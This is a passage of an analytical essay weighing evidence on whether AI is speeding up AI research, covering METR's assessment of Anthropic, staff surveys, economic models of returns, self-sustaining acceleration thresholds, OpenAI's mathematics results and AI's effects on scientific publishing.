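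| Human time the task would take | Agents' success rate, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Progress in the models has been much steadier. OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The use of agents roughly quadrupled in two months, but the index rose only about 17% faster than Epoch's trend. Part of the difference is timing, since research done in October can only improve later models, but there is still no sign in these figures that returns have improved.

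In September, Anthropic estimated that its AI model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under high-level human supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup must come mainly from AI helping people with the rest of the work.

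### How much faster researchers work

The most direct test is to assign researchers to different AI tools at random. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this method. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. It covered only one task, which had a clear score, and counted human hours but not the models' computing costs.

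Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to estimate how much coding agents had raised research output. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so research output must have risen by less than eightfold. Under several standard economic models, Kwa found that coding agents had still more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and other METR researchers disagree with it. If AI systems write longer programs to do the same job, the gain is smaller than Kwa estimated.

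Staff surveys give much higher figures. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with the company's newest model as without AI. By October, users of its most capable internal model put the gain at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticised a survey of this kind for its sample size and question framing, and cited research in which people had struggled to judge how much AI helped them.

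OpenAI surveyed research staff on what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without them, each person does 1.67 times as much with agents. In answer to a separate question, the median respondent was willing to give up 30% of the team's computing power.

| Source | Comparison | Gain in research labour |
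|---|---|---|
| OpenAI survey, November 2026 | Agents against 40% of headcount | 1.7 times |
| METR pilot, November 2026 | Newer model against older model, one task | 1.8 times |
| Kwa, July 2026 | Inferred from code written | more than 2 times |
| Anthropic poll, March 2026 | Newest model against no AI | about 4 times |
| Anthropic polls, October 2026 | Best internal model against no AI | about 12 times |

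Some of this spread reflects real differences. The internal model that Anthropic's staff used in October was newer and more capable than anything available in March. People may also be reluctant to trade away colleagues, which would make the OpenAI figure too low. But the largest of the five figures is seven times the smallest, and the highest figures come from the weakest method.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

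From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, including scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, and about 15 interviews. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

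The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. After October 2025, it rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate, in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

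METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it was very uncertain about this figure, and thought other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone. This is consistent with the limit of 1.35 times implied by Anthropic's 26% figure.

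Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. METR's team also disagreed among themselves about some of the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

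Public evidence therefore supports the doubling better than it supports the claim that AI caused 80% of it. Even the doubling could be an overestimate, because the index measures tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison.

Publicly available models have also improved quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic describes an earlier trend of doubling every seven months. But Tadepalli attributed less than half of past growth to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so a shorter doubling time doesn't by itself show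 that research effort has become more productive.

### What the doubling implies about returns

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much extra research labour it would take to double the pace of progress. The argument has three steps:

1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** Models improve because of better algorithms and more training computation. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
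2. **From algorithms to labour.** If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour. Labour then has to increase 4-fold to 9-fold.
3. **Allowing for harder problems.** Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour needed to sustain the new pace keeps rising. After several months, Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold.

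On these figures, ten times as much labour makes algorithms improve two to three times as fast, so research productivity has fallen to 20–30% of its earlier level. Progress still sped up because AI increased S by more than diminishing returns reduced the output from each unit of S.

However, Cotra inferred this fall in research productivity from assumptions rather than measuring it. Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in polls, but METR considers those polls very weak evidence. If AI had only doubled research labour, as some of the lower figures suggest, and algorithms were improving twice as fast, research productivity would not have fallen. To settle the matter, researchers need a better measure of how much work AI adds.

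They also need to know how much computing power went into experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for *training*, but companies use computing power for research as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for tests. He uses a model in which

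software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If both inputs increase by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and computing power for 45%. Multiplying METR's estimate of 80% by that 55% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

If AI makes extra computing power worth buying, in one sense AI caused the whole acceleration, including the part that came from the extra computing power. But in a software intelligence explosion, researchers can't get more computing power each time they become more productive. So Tadepalli's lower figure is the relevant one for predicting such an explosion, if he is right about how much computing power Anthropic added.

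### What a self-sustaining acceleration would look like

People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI helping with AI research to AI designing its successors alone, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, avoids the term. In a note published by METR, two of its co-authors say they instead ask whether the feedback from better models to faster research is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

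A single doubling of the pace isn't enough to show a self-sustaining acceleration. If AI tools made research twice as fast and then stopped improving it, the index would rise along a steeper but still straight line. Hiring and growing computing power could also bend the line upwards without much help from AI. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the slope would keep getting steeper even if the number of people and computers stayed the same.

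Cunningham and colleagues estimate roughly that each point on the Epoch index raises research productivity, meaning what a given staff can achieve, by about 9%, which is below the threshold of about 15%. At 9% a point, doubling software efficiency makes research about 50% more productive, but a 100% increase would be needed to offset the growing difficulty of the problems.

The gap looks larger over a year. If the index rises by 16.4 points a year, as OpenAI's has, research productivity would have to increase about tenfold each year to meet the threshold. At 9% a point, it would increase about fourfold.

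Anthropic's polls allow a crude check. The reported gain tripled from 4 times in March to 12 times in October, a rate of 6.6-fold a year. If the company's index rose by 16.4 points a year, the gain grew by about 12% a point. If the index rose by 28 points a year, twice Epoch's trend for the industry, the gain grew by about 7% a point. Both figures are below 15%, even though self-reports probably overstate the gains. But the two polls asked different groups of people, and the companies' internal indices may not use the same scale, so the threshold could still be close.

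Chan and colleagues similarly write that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation rests on about a year of faster growth at one company, which is too short a period to tell whether growth has moved to a faster but steady rate or is still accelerating.

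Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Early in November the company wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra judged from METR's report that it already had. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The threshold does not require the acceleration to be self-sustaining.

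METR saw no evidence that bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computing power would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

### Progress on 372 mathematics problems

Mathematics needs no laboratory and little money, so AI might change its returns more than those of other fields. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

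No group of mathematicians has ever produced so many results at once. This could mean returns to mathematical research have recovered. It could also mean mathematicians had built up a stock of unsolved problems over many decades, some of which anyone with enough time and breadth of knowledge could have solved, and the model worked through those in one pass. A backlog can be cleared only once, so the number of results doesn't show how many problems the same effort would solve next time.

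If the backlog explanation is right, returns should be roughly logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt described, and each tenfold increase in total effort should solve about the same number of problems. If the first pass solved 372, solving the next 372 with the same model would take nine times as much computing power as the first pass. A better model might change this by bringing harder problems within reach, as a more powerful telescope does in Rescher's account of science. The number of problems solved would then depend on how fast models improve, but returns to using any one model would still diminish.

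There are two reasons to doubt that the reachable problems are running out. A single prompt is a small effort, so the model might solve many of the remaining 3,600 or so problems if it worked on them for longer. Mathematicians also use new results to pose new problems. A useful test would be to give the same model ten times the computing power and see how many of the unsolved problems it solves.

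The count also gives every problem equal weight, although in Wagner-Döbler's records of 19th-century mathematics, returns diminished only for high-quality results. It will take years to find out whether returns have recovered, because that depends on how many of the 372 results other mathematicians build on.

### More papers on fewer topics

Scientists in other fields were using AI tools long before chatbots existed. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22% less. Hao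 and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards fields that already have plenty of data.

Scientists who adopt new tools may already have been more productive, or had more money and larger teams, so the threefold difference in papers doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's productivity. The narrowing matters because when more people work on the same questions, they duplicate each other's efforts more often, which lowers λ. A drop of under 5% is small, though, and most of the papers came out before AI agents could do research tasks.

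The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025) that AI might do more harm than this. The number of papers has grown much faster than progress, so they think something other than the production of papers must be holding science back. One candidate is scientists' limited attention. If AI multiplies the number of papers, each new idea will have to compete with more of them. They also warn that researchers often misuse machine learning, producing errors that others don't notice, and that accurate predictions can remove the incentive to understand why something happens. For example, astronomers could have kept improving an Earth-centred model of the planets by adding more circles to it, so a good enough prediction machine might have delayed the discovery that the planets go round the Sun.

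One reply is that the stagnation itself is uncertain. Some measures of it, such as the steep fall in disruptiveness scores, partly reflected missing data. AI can also help check work. When Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on past changes to its software, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. A similar reviewer for scientific papers could reduce errors and save readers' time. The argument also applies less to AI research, where researchers can soon see that a method trains a better model, whether or not they have read the paper about it.

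Kapoor and Narayanan have since put more weight on what AI can do. They and Rishi Bommasani wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI is transformative and that its abilities will probably keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, measurements that rely on checkable tasks, such as METR's index, will overstate how much research as a whole is speeding up.

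Evidence from inside the companies only partly supports this. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Engineers can test such code, so AI doesn't always do well on tasks that are easy to check. On the most open-ended coding problems at Anthropic, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, although another copy of Claude judged the results.

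The hardest thing to check in advance is whether an idea is worth pursuing. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time, and its best model in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly, so the models weren't necessarily better than researchers at choosing a direction overall, but they were improving. At OpenAI, researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind its latest models. Some researchers working on the initial training had developed ideas with an agent. One of them still claimed to be better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.
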